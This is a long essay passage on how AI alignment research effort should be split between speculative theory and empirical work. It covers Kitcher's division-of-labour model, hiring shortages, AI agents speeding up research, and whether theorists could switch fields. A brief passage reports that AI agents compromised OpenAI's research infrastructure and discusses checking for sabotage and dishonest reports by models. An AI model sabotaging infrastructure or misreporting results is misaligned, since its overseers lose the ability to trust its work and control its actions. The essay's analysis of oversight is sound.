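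In the model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people who use it and levels off at the chance that the method can work at all. For example, ten researchers have two methods, exactly one of which can work. It is method A with probability 0.75 and method B with probability 0.25. If *n* people use the workable method, they solve the problem with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, as if each had an independent 30 per cent chance. With all ten on A, the chance of success is 0.75 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 73 per cent. With seven on A and three on B, it is 0.75 × (1 − 0.7⁷) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.7³), or about 85 per cent.

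| On A | On B | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 72.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 79.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 83.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 85.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 85.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 83.2% |

The tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point, because nine others have probably solved the problem already if A can solve it. The first person on B adds 7.5 points. For success curves of this shape, Kitcher derives the best number to put on A:

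*N*/2 + ln(*q*A/*q*B)/2*k*

*N* is the number of researchers, *q*A and *q*B are the chances that each method can work, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Here *k* is about 0.36 and the answer is 6.5, so seven and six are almost equally good. Putting all ten interchangeable people on A makes sense only if A's chance of being workable is above about 96 per cent.

Now suppose that three of the ten would be useless on A but as good as anyone on B. Putting all ten on A is then no better than putting seven there, so the chance of success falls to 69 per cent. Moving the three to B still raises it to 85 per cent. If all ten were interchangeable, moving three would add 16.4 points through B but lose 4.1 points on A. Moving these three specialists does not reduce A's chance, so they should work on B even if its chance is tiny, provided that they have nothing better to do and do not use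 money or supervision that A needs.

Kitcher also asked whether scientists would find a good split between methods by themselves. If they want only a prize, and everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of it, a method becomes less attractive as more people join it. In the example with interchangeable people, one person would leave A for B, because working alone on B gives a 7.5 per cent chance of the prize and staying on A gives 7.3 per cent. Nobody would follow, because two people on B would have only a 6.4 per cent chance each. That one move raises the community's chance of success to 79.5 per cent, which is about half of the possible gain. Kitcher suggests that stubbornness and personal loyalties can also help to keep people working on an unpopular method.

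Splitting researchers between methods can also reduce the chance of success. Kitcher considers a second kind of curve, on which a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. If each method needed all ten researchers to reach its full potential, his formula would give a 75 per cent chance of success with everyone on A, but only 64 per cent with a seven–three split. A speculative agenda with one to five researchers could easily be below its critical mass, in which case the field should probably enlarge it or drop it.

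One can crudely apply the first kind of curve to the whole field by treating all speculative agendas as method B. By McAleese's counts, about 2 per cent of technical researchers work on them. Whether that share is too large depends on how likely the field would be to solve the problem if everyone worked on a method that can work. If that chance is 97 per cent, a 2 per cent share is right only if the mainstream approach is about 28 times as likely to be workable as the speculative ones. The figure falls to about nine times if the chance is 90 per cent, and to about twice if it is 50 per cent. The smaller a field is relative to its problem, then, the more it should concentrate on the approach most likely to work. Someone could therefore think alignment extremely hard and still oppose long shots, unless they also thought the mainstream approach was likely to fail.

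### Objections to the model

The gain from putting researchers on B depends heavily on B working exactly where A fails. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, to simplify the algebra, and says that dropping the assumption gives qualitatively similar results. That is true of the ten-person example, but the gain nearly disappears. If B had the same 25 per cent chance whether or not A was workable, the best split would be eight people on A and two on B, which would raise the chance of success by only 1.5 points, from 72.9 to 74.4 per cent. A long shot is valuable mainly as insurance, so its supporters need to show that it could succeed in the circumstances that would defeat everything else. Christiano argues for ARC in this way.

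Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer, which may be true for a question about a molecule, but alignment researchers do not agree on what would count as a solution for superintelligent AI. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity?* points out that formal models of this kind generally assume one fixed set of standards for the whole community, and finds that a community can do better under certain conditions if its scientists have different standards.

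The probabilities are another difficulty. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) argue that a method either can work or cannot, so chemistry based on phlogiston never had a chance of explaining chemical reactions. On this view, a figure like 0.75 can only express how much a community is willing to bet. A funder can still do Kitcher's calculation with its own bets, but people who disagree about the odds will disagree about how to divide the researchers. Someone 97 per cent sure of A would put all ten on it. But the philosopher Alvin Goldman noted that such disagreement may spread researchers across methods without any planning.

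Muldoon and Weisberg also tested whether scientists who know less than those in Kitcher's model would still divide themselves well. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project according to how much each expected to add. The scientists divided sensibly when they could all see what everyone else was doing. When each could see only colleagues within about half the maximum distance, a majority chose the easier project, and when they could see less than a third of the maximum distance, nobody chose the harder one. They didn't realise how crowded the easier project was, so they overestimated what they would add to it. Nguyen and Barnett found that people in AI safety can make a similar mistake about who works on what.

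Mistaken beliefs about difficulty caused smaller errors, putting between 1 and 12 per cent of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, usually the easier one. In one run with only 50 scientists, about 17 per cent were wrongly on the harder project, so a small field might put too many people on long shots. These simulations give reason to doubt that a good division will arise by itself, but a funder who knows the numbers can still calculate one.

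In Kitcher's model the two groups also learn nothing from each other. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) argues that this suits a race to a single answer, such as the structure of DNA, but not most research. In one of its examples, a group of chemists made artificial DNA bases, a second group built them into a strand, and a third studied the strand's stability by computer. In the paper's simulation, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches, and "mavericks" who avoid what others have tried do far better than "followers". But *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that the simulation fails to establish any reason to divide the work.

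How much the groups should communicate is also unclear. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who heard from only a few colleagues reached the truth more often than those who heard from everyone. In groups of ten, however, the fully connected scientists settled on an answer about five times faster. If speculative and empirical researchers learn from each other, a theorist may contribute to experiments without changing jobs, and the formula at the start of this section overstates the opportunity cost of her choice.

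Perhaps the most important objection is that Kitcher assumes researchers are interchangeable. He acknowledges that he left out differences in talent, and that the need to retrain may keep scientists from moving between fields. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) calls the idea that scientists can change method at no cost the "Painless Transferability Assumption". He compares the scientists in such models to a frictionless fluid, and thinks real ones are more like a thick liquid or, in some cases, a solid. Because each switch takes time and money, he would divide the work when scientists are choosing a doctoral programme or applying for a first post, instead of trying to convert them later. For alignment, this suggests that a funder who wants more experimenters would do better to influence newcomers than to close a group of established theorists.

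Muldoon's *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* (2017) later reversed the usual set-up by modelling scientists who have fixed skills and look for problems that suit them. Kasirzadeh, in a review of *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, which includes the chapter, notes that the model adds costs for learning skills, equipment and collaboration. On this view, a logician who works on agent foundations may have chosen the subject because her skills are useful there, and taking it away would not give her different skills.

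## What is scarce in empirical safety work

The first premise of the charge is that able researchers are the scarce resource in AI safety. People who hire for empirical teams describe a narrower shortage. By late 2025, many saw more promising juniors than they could take on and too few experienced people to supervise them. If they are right, the field loses far more when a speculative project attracts someone who could have led an empirical team than when it attracts someone who would have joined as a junior.

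### Whom empirical teams want

Most of the evidence comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, a programme that places new researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. For the first, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues (the first name is a forum username) held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. They sorted people into three types, though they noted that few fit only one:

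- *Connectors* are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and come up with new research agendas. Most can also design and run experiments. Paul Christiano is one of the examples.
- *Iterators* are strong experimenters. They run an experiment, learn from it quickly and run the next one, often on an agenda that somebody else began.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful as researchers, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

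In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, and wanted experienced people who could work through it and cope with a huge codebase. Small organisations also wanted Iterators. They had little use for another Connector, because a Connector had usually founded the organisation to pursue his or her own ideas. Organisations with about 20 staff needed Amplifiers. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

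This gives the first premise some support, since employers wanted more able experimenters. However, yams and colleagues interviewed existing organisations, which one reader compared to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector who founds a new organisation doesn't fill anyone's vacancy, so the interviews probably understate what Connectors are worth to the field. They also provide little evidence about agent foundations. The report concentrated on prosaic work, and yams and colleagues thought there were few openings for theorists outside it.

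For the second round, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He found many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once. Bad hires do them serious harm, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. A theorist who has worked only with other theorists may struggle to get such a recommendation, however able she is.

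Some larger organisations had people free to supervise, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. The leading AI companies need senior software engineers to put a safety method into a product, and they mostly fill those posts from their existing staff.

Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Teichman wrote in a later comment that AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years. The companies were starting to look for people who combined the two types, or for Iterators with exceptionally good "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

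Both studies report impressions. Teichman describes his as a synthesis and gives almost no counts, and MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field. MATS also trains junior researchers and asked for donations in the same post, so it had a reason to conclude that the field needs programmes like its own. Its finding that employers can't absorb the juniors is more believable because it goes against that interest. The forecast about Connectors is weaker evidence. The interviewees' predictions in 2024 were mixed, and MATS has not systematically checked how accurate the earlier report was.

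In spring 2026, the organisers of a new training residency argued that the worst shortage is of generalists who can run programmes, manage projects, make grants or start organisations. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They also counted about seven fellowships for everyone else, with around 300 places. In their experience, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract five or fewer. They thought the field was getting smaller returns from extra researchers, especially outside the top tenth.

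They were advertising a programme for generalists, and explicitly did not claim that generalists do more good than researchers. But their figure for fellowships is high compared with McAleese's estimate of about 600 technical researchers in September 2025. Even if many fellows work on policy or attend more than one programme, the field is training far more junior researchers each year than it has been adding to its staff.

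### What the shortage of supervisors implies

Suppose a speculative programme closes and one of its younger members applies to an empirical team whose supervisors are fully occupied. If the team hires her, it turns away someone else, who may not find another place in the field because supervisors on other teams are fully occupied too. If it hires both, everyone gets less supervision. In either case the field gains much less than one researcher.

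The expected loss is much larger for someone who can supervise. In a comment on the 2024 study, yams estimated that one manager makes it possible to hire another five to ten Iterators. If the manager gets credit for half their output, she is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided that the team could not have hired them without her. If there is a one-in-five chance that she would have done this job, and the post would otherwise stay empty, the expected loss is 0.5 to 1 researcher-equivalents. That is 10 to 20 times the loss for the committed theorist in the earlier illustration.

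So an average over a programme's members could miss most of its opportunity cost. A critic should look for the two or three members who could lead experiments, and a defender needs to explain why there are none. Long experience in theory isn't enough to lead experiments, which also requires recognising when a result is probably a bug and when a project deserves another month. But the Connectors in the 2024 study mostly had that experimental knowledge as well as their theoretical interests.

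Readers of the 2024 study also discussed whether more Iterators would soon run out of useful work. One suggested that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably taken most of the easy problems. In reply, yams said that interviewees often wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, and thought that each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. On this account, there is plenty of experimental work, but new experimenters need managers to get much of it done.

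### Costs that do not depend on anyone moving

A speculative programme can take resources from empirical work even if none of its researchers would ever do an experiment. It also uses money, mentors, managers and computing power, which may be easier to move to empirical work than the researchers are.

Suppose a programme employs 20 mathematicians for $5 million a year, and all of them would otherwise work in mathematics departments. The programme then takes no people from empirical teams, but its budget could pay for ten empirical researchers at $500,000 each, including their computing. If those teams can supervise only two more people, though, the field loses the work of two researchers, at least until the teams find more supervisors. The residency organisers expected funding for AI safety to grow considerably over the next two to three years, and worried that much of it would go unused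 for lack of people to spend it well. If that happened, the opportunity cost of the programme's funding would be smaller.

Speculative alignment research takes mentors away from empirical work only when those mentors could supervise either kind. An experimenter might lose a mentor if Christiano takes on two fellows at ARC, but not if a logician takes on two fellows in agent foundations.

The support staff may be the most fungible people in a speculative organisation. Someone who runs the operations of a theory institute could move to an empirical one with little retraining. yams and colleagues found that the skills of Amplifiers transfer fairly well between fields, and the residency organisers think such people are the hardest to find. A speculative programme could therefore take talent from empirical work by employing an operations manager, even if none of its theorists would have done empirical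 work. The loss is probably modest for a group of four or five people who need little managing.

Computing power is less of an issue, because agent foundations uses almost none and ARC tests its ideas on small networks. Safety research as a whole usually needs much less of it than training leading models does, as Anthropic pointed out when it published figures on its own computing (reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Empirical safety teams can still run short, since they compete with the rest of the company for machines.

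Computing power that one project gives up would not necessarily go to safety either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on a model called Astra in August. Within a week, researchers had cut the computing they gave to Astra-class models by 59 per cent in the workloads that the company analysed, but had increased their use of other models by enough to offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. Computing power clearly moves between projects much faster than people do, but the company's priorities determine where it goes.

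### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Moving people between agendas is useful only if they can add to the work already under way. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that leading alignment researchers mostly don't "stack". By his definition, highly skilled researchers stack if quadrupling their team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed that whenever someone with vision and drive arrived in alignment, they started a new research direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not speed each other up, and Wentworth's did not speed up either of them. Soares thought one such person might work twice as fast with good support staff and a few like-minded colleagues. He had tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction, but none had worked.

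Soares considered this normal for a young field and hoped at least one of the directions was right. But it worried him, because it meant recruiting more people would not shorten the work much. In his deliberately crude model, every visionary succeeds after 30 years on their own path, so the first solution arrives 30 years after the first visionary starts, however many others join.

One reader objected that research does not take a fixed amount of time. If each path takes 30 years on average but is equally likely to succeed at any moment, *n* people on separate paths should expect their first success in 30/*n* years. Ten visionaries would expect to wait three years, the same as if they could divide the work of one path perfectly among themselves. This result holds only if a path can succeed almost immediately. If each path takes at least 10 years and then another 20 on average, the expected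 wait is 10 + 20/*n* years. Ten people would reduce it from 30 years to 12, but a hundred would reduce it only to 10.2. Soares is therefore right to the extent that deep ideas require a minimum number of years of one person's thought.

Another objection resembles Kitcher's case for dividing researchers between methods. Most approaches will probably fail, so adding people raises the chance that somebody is pursuing a good one. Soares accepts much of this. Other readers pointed out that a person who enters the field now can read why a dozen obvious ideas don't work and start closer to a solution. Researchers may therefore build on each other's work more than their separate agendas suggest.

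Readers also questioned the evidence from Soares's own attempts. A good theorist may not be a good manager, and even professional managers expect larger teams to be less efficient per person. One reader blamed the culture of alignment forums, where people gain more standing by inventing their own framework than by extending someone else's. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published. If this is the cause, different incentives could help alignment researchers combine their efforts better.

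Soares's claim is about people who lead agendas and has little bearing on Iterators. A team can divide a backlog of 50 experiments among ten people if somebody can supervise them, so a theorist who becomes an Iterator could add something to an empirical programme. A visionary who moves would either start another agenda or assist on someone else's, where she would give up most of what made her unusual. Closing one speculative agenda to strengthen another looks even worse on his account, since the second would gain a helper and nobody would continue the first.

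### AI agents as a substitute for researchers

All of this assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true at the AI companies. According to OpenAI's September report, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI followed this report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure was 5.7 agent workdays a day for each researcher by October.

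Success rates are more informative than running time, which doesn't show whether the work was any good. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Results also vary a lot by kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79 per cent for checking on training runs but a failure rate of 75 per cent for the code that serves models to users.

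OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth. The median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents produce as much as ten without, so agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. If all 600 of McAleese's technical researchers got the same benefit, the gain would equal hiring another 400, about four times the generous estimate of how many people do speculative work. The comparison is rough, because a survey answer isn't a measurement and most of OpenAI's research is not about safety.

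Independent evidence also suggests a large effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, there was no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

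When agents greatly increase output, the value of an extra person depends on what she can do. Agents reduce the need for a junior who would have spent her days launching runs and plotting results, but they make a senior researcher more productive if she can keep several of them usefully occupied. Teichman's interviewees had already noticed this difference among engineers. Experienced engineers could spot and correct bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accepted it and left code that someone later had to rewrite.

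Judgement becomes scarcer as agents speed up the rest of the work. Suppose an experimenter spends 80 per cent of her time on work that agents can do ten times faster, and the other 20 per cent on choosing questions and judging results. With agents, she finishes a project about 3.6 times faster, and choosing and judging take up 71 per cent of her time. Even if agents could do their share a hundred times faster than she can, she would finish only 4.8 times faster than she did without them. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

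It is harder to say how long human judgement will stay scarce. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents by giving them the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

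Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The results still agree with interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. But the same researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its GPT-6.2 Astra model, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. I would therefore treat the expected rise in the value of Connectors as a forecast for the next few years at most.

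Safety work also needs people because the agents that run the experiments may be the systems whose safety is in doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A team that studies sabotage can't accept a report from a model that might commit it without checking the report. Trusted people have to design checks that would catch a dishonest result, so their time may stay scarce for longer in safety than in other AI research.

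Money is also becoming a closer substitute for researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of ag time a day in October at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A funder who doesn't hire a theorist could spend the salary on agents for an experienced experimenter, without having to find another junior researcher or a supervisor. It therefore matters more that speculative and empirical research draw on the same funds, even as losing a junior experimenter matters less.

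AI is changing theoretical work too. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. The rest took effort to check, and the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. When alignment theorists can state a conjecture precisely, as ARC's researchers try to do, AI may soon do much of the work of proving it. A proof checker cannot establish that a definition of "agent" or "harm" is the right one, so people will probably spend more of their time on definitions.

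A theorist whose main skill is proving things may therefore become easier to replace in her current job, while the junior experimental job she might have taken instead is also disappearing. If employers come to want Connectors as much as Teichman's interviewees expect, the opportunity-cost objection will apply most strongly to people like Christiano, who could plausibly lead experiments.

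## The reply that theorists would not otherwise do empirical work

Defenders of speculative research often reply that theorists would not become experimenters if their programmes closed, or would be poor ones. David Manheim, an advocate of mathematical research on AI safety, made this argument briefly in 2023. He granted that if the people likely to do such research "were all just as well suited" to safety work on deep learning, they might do more good there, but he denied that they are and gave no evidence.

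Manheim's denial is probably true, but it doesn't defeat the charge. It would be true even if only a few mathematicians were bad at machine learning. A theorist can also be less suited to experiments and still do more good by running them. If a typical year of empirical work does as much good as three typical years of speculative work, a theorist who is average in her own field but only half as good as the average experimenter would do 1.5 times as much good by switching. Manheim needs the stronger claim that most of these people would be much worse at experiments, or would not do them at all.

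### The four parts of fungibility

Fungibility is the degree to which a researcher would move to another area and be productive there. For a theorist who might move to empirical safety work, it has four parts:

- *Skills.* She has an aptitude for experiments, including the judgement to tell a finding from a bug.
- *Willingness.* She wants the work enough to start it and keep going.
- *Retraining.* She can learn what she lacks while the work still matters.
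- *Hiring.* Some team would take her.

In the earlier formula, willingness and hiring mostly determine *a*, the chance that a theorist would otherwise do empirical work. Skills and retraining mostly determine *p*, how productive she would be at it.

A theorist who lacks even one of the four requirements can't move into empirical work. For example, a topologist might program well, worry about AI and learn the basics of machine learning in three months. But if she knows nobody on an empirical team who could recommend her, and the teams she applies to have no supervisor free, she meets only the first three requirements, and ending her theory grant would not make her an experimenter.

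A famous professor could have the opposite problem. A company might hire him for his reputation, and he might be keen and learn the tools quickly but never become good at judging experimental results. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026), one machine-learning professor compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

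If a theorist had an independent 70 per cent chance of passing each part, she would have only a 24 per cent chance of passing all four. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone who passes one part is more likely to pass the others. For example, someone who wants an empirical job will study for it and meet people who can recommend her.

AI is making a lack of programming skill less of an obstacle. The researcher David Demitri Africa expects AI to take over nearly all the routine work of running alignment experiments within 6 to 12 months, and argues that organisations should not hire people mainly to do it. A mathematician who writes as alkjash tells colleagues put off by machine learning that language models can now handle the matrix multiplication, which leaves people to choose good questions. alkjash also thinks nobody has better taste than mathematicians, but taste in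 theorems may not carry over to experiments, where a researcher has to guess which messy result is worth another week of work. Theorists therefore need less retraining than they did when Manheim wrote, but the junior posts where they could have learnt that judgement are also becoming scarcer.

### What mathematicians say about their own preferences

The clearest evidence about theorists' willingness to do empirical work comes from *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a 2022 forum discussion. A graduate student in mathematics thought AI safety research would be valuable for her to do. She had taken a semester of machine learning and read about five safety papers, but none of it appealed to her. As an undergraduate she had worked on problems she found dull, and she was relieved to stop. She said she had to find a problem "cool" to be successful or happy working on it. Another participant,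 writing a master's thesis in category theory, had tried to connect that subject with AI safety and also found nothing related to machine learning appealing.

These statements concern willingness more than ability. The graduate student did not say she was incapable of machine learning, and her research fields, graph theory and computational complexity, are close to computer science. She was also not drawn to every speculative agenda. She liked problems that can be solved without reference to how the real world works, and found that AI safety mostly involves turning real-world questions into mathematics. Without a suitable problem, she would probably have continued her existing research.

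Alex Altair gives a different reason in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). He thinks one more person generally does more good by helping to slow down AI than by working on agent foundations, but that his comparative advantage in theory outweighs the difference in his own case. If he had followed his view of what helps most on average, he would have gone into policy or advocacy rather than joined an empirical team.

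Altair chose not to work on neural networks partly because far more people already worked on them than on agent foundations. Even within agent foundations, he has never found decision theory or game theory very interesting, though both are core topics.

Tsimerman makes a similar case for mathematicians as a group. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable working when they don't know the answer. But one of his questions is how to use the numbers inside a neural network to extract what it has learned. Experimenters study that too, so his argument supports using mathematical methods more than it supports keeping mathematicians away from current models.

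There is less direct evidence about verification researchers and neuroscientists. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, including one on verifying constraint-solving software and another on verifying AI safety at the hardware level. These grants let specialists work on safety without leaving their speciality. They show that a funder finds this worthwhile, but not what the specialists would have done without the money.

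### Comparative advantage

Altair put his mathematical ability at about the level of a student halfway through the first semester of graduate school. This is compatible with his claim to an advantage in theory, because a comparative advantage depends on what a person gives up and does not require being better than other people.

Suppose Mara and Tom can each spend a year on experiments, on theorems, or on a mixture of the two. The numbers are invented.

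| | Experiments in a year | Theorems in a year | Experiments given up per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Tom | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Mara is better at both kinds of work. But she could run two experiments in the time it takes her to prove a theorem, while Tom could run only one in the time it takes him. Tom therefore has the comparative advantage in theory, and Mara has it in experiments.

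If both split their year equally between experiments and theory, they produce 7.5 experiments and 4.5 theorems between them. If Tom does only theory and Mara spends three-quarters of her year on experiments, they produce 9 experiments and the same 4.5 theorems, solely because they divide the work better.

Comparative advantage determines who should do theory if anyone does, but not whether theory is worth doing. If a theorem is worth between one and two experiments, Tom should do theory and Mara should run experiments. If it is worth more than two, both should do theory. If it is worth half an experiment, both should run experiments, since Tom's three experiments are worth twice as much as his three theorems. A critic can therefore accept that a theorist has a comparative advantage in theory and still want her to switch to empirical work.

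The defence is much stronger when the theorist is very bad at experiments. If Tom could finish only three experiments in ten years, he should do theory whenever a theorem is worth more than a tenth of an experiment. So Altair's argument depends on how much worse he would be at the alternative and how much more valuable the alternative is. He says how he thinks the two balance but gives no figure for either.

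### Four people who might move

The reply works much better for some kinds of researcher than for others. The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

| Person | Skills | Willingness | Retraining | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category theorist with tenure | Doubtful | Low | A year or more | Unlikely |
| Computational neuroscientist who writes machine-learning code daily | Good | Uncertain | Weeks or months | Plausible |
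| Verification engineer | Good for some roles | Uncertain | Several months | Plausible for some roles |
| Strong undergraduate who has not specialised | Promising but untested | Open | Little beyond her normal education | Difficult at first |

The category theorist fits the reply best. She has spent perhaps twenty years on work that uses no data, and her reputation means little to an empirical team. She would have to leave a secure post and compete with people half her age who have more relevant experience. Even if she were willing, she would probably be less productive at first than the junior applicant she displaced.

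Her most likely alternative used to be more category theory, but that may be changing. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman predicts that AI will be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that the career they would train for may not exist. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a post by an academic mathematician, describes senior colleagues who are leaving for leading AI companies, and says that some of them have not considered the risk of extinction for even five minutes.

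If the category theorist would otherwise follow them, a job in speculative alignment might keep her from speeding up AI, but empirical safety work would gain nobody if she lost that job. The mathematician who wrote the post thinks it would be much easier to persuade colleagues not to join these companies than to steer them into technical alignment. Some readers suggested that mathematicians consider ARC, ARIA's mathematical work, Vanessa Kosoy's research on the theory of learning agents, or efforts to raise human intelligence. Most of these options would keep them in theory or take them out of AI research.

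A computational neuroscientist can't easily claim that she lacks the skills for empirical work. She may already fit classifiers to recordings from neurons, and building a white-box lie detector involves doing much the same with a network's activations. She is also used to noisy data and to analyses that turn out to be wrong. MATS offers a project on how neural networks represent the world, and its mentors look for significant experience in research (such as a PhD in any field), software engineering or machine-learning engineering. One of the fellowships alkjash recommends, PIBBSS, gives researchers from fields including neuroscience about three months with a mentor in AI safety.

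For her, the reply depends almost entirely on whether she would be willing to do empirical alignment work. If she joined a brain-inspired programme because she was worried about AI, she might well turn to interpretability when it closed. If she joined because it paid her to think about the brain, she would probably return to a neuroscience laboratory. Her skills would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would the programme have kept her from empirical alignment work.

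**The verification engineer** is between these two. She writes software, so she could soon help an empirical team build secure test environments or check code that AI has written. Designing training experiments would take longer to learn, and it might suit her less because she is used to proving that a program works on every possible input, while an experimenter usually has to draw conclusions from a sample. If no safety programme employed her, she could take a job verifying chips or aircraft software.

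She may also already do some empirical safety work, such as testing how well language models write proofs for their code. One of ARIA's 15 projects involves both Theorem, where the verification researcher Jason Gross works, and Redwood Research, a safety group that mostly runs experiments. Moving someone between such projects might barely be a change of field.

The reply is weakest for undergraduates. They would have to train for years on either path, so choosing empirical work takes little extra time. They have no reputation to lose and may not yet know whether they prefer proofs or experiments. If a speculative programme recruits them, nobody can truthfully say that they were bound to become theorists.

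The immediate loss to empirical work could still be small, because teams fill junior posts easily. The larger loss would come later, if the theorist could have become an experienced supervisor. Gaining that experience might take five years or more, so the later loss matters less to a critic who expects the crucial work to be over by then.

### Can theorists know what they would otherwise do?

A theorist has an obvious motive to believe that she could not have done more urgent work, since the belief lets her continue with work she enjoys and feel that nobody loses by it. Manheim and Altair both favoured the kind of research they were defending, and neither tested his claim. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth accuses researchers of turning away from hard theory and then inventing a reason. Theorists could also avoid dull experiments and invent a reason for doing so.

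People can also underestimate themselves, and organisers who bring people into AI safety find that some very capable candidates stay away for this reason. A theorist who says she would be useless at experiments may be sincere but mistaken. What she says about what bores her is probably more reliable, especially if she has tried it, as the graduate student had. What she has done is better evidence than either statement. MATS lets people apply to several tracks with one general application, so a theory applicant who also applies to the empirical track has shown some willingness to do either.

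Tastes also respond to prestige. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that in the years before his Fields Medal he gave up side projects he enjoyed for work he thought would impress the mathematicians judging his record. As a graduate student, he had hoped to avoid analytic number theory, his least favourite subject as an undergraduate, but his supervisor gave him a problem in it, and solving it produced his first research result. A participant in the 2022 discussion said more generally that people often find a subject more interesting as they get better at it.

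Institutions are now giving mathematical safety research some of the prestige and money it lacked. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* in late 2025, and its announcement said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a clear way in. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety. Tsimerman has co-founded an institute in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will develop methods for quantifying AI risks. According to Be Giant, it will also bring people together and teach them existing theories quickly, and its first full research semester starts in January 2027.

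Most of this attracts mathematicians to new problems while letting them keep their methods. Tsimerman himself hopes that mathematicians will prove that systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. His example therefore doesn't show that prestige would lead a category theorist to run experiments. But few institutions have offered senior mathematicians a similarly prestigious route into experimental work, so it would be unwise to conclude that the mathematicians would refuse it.

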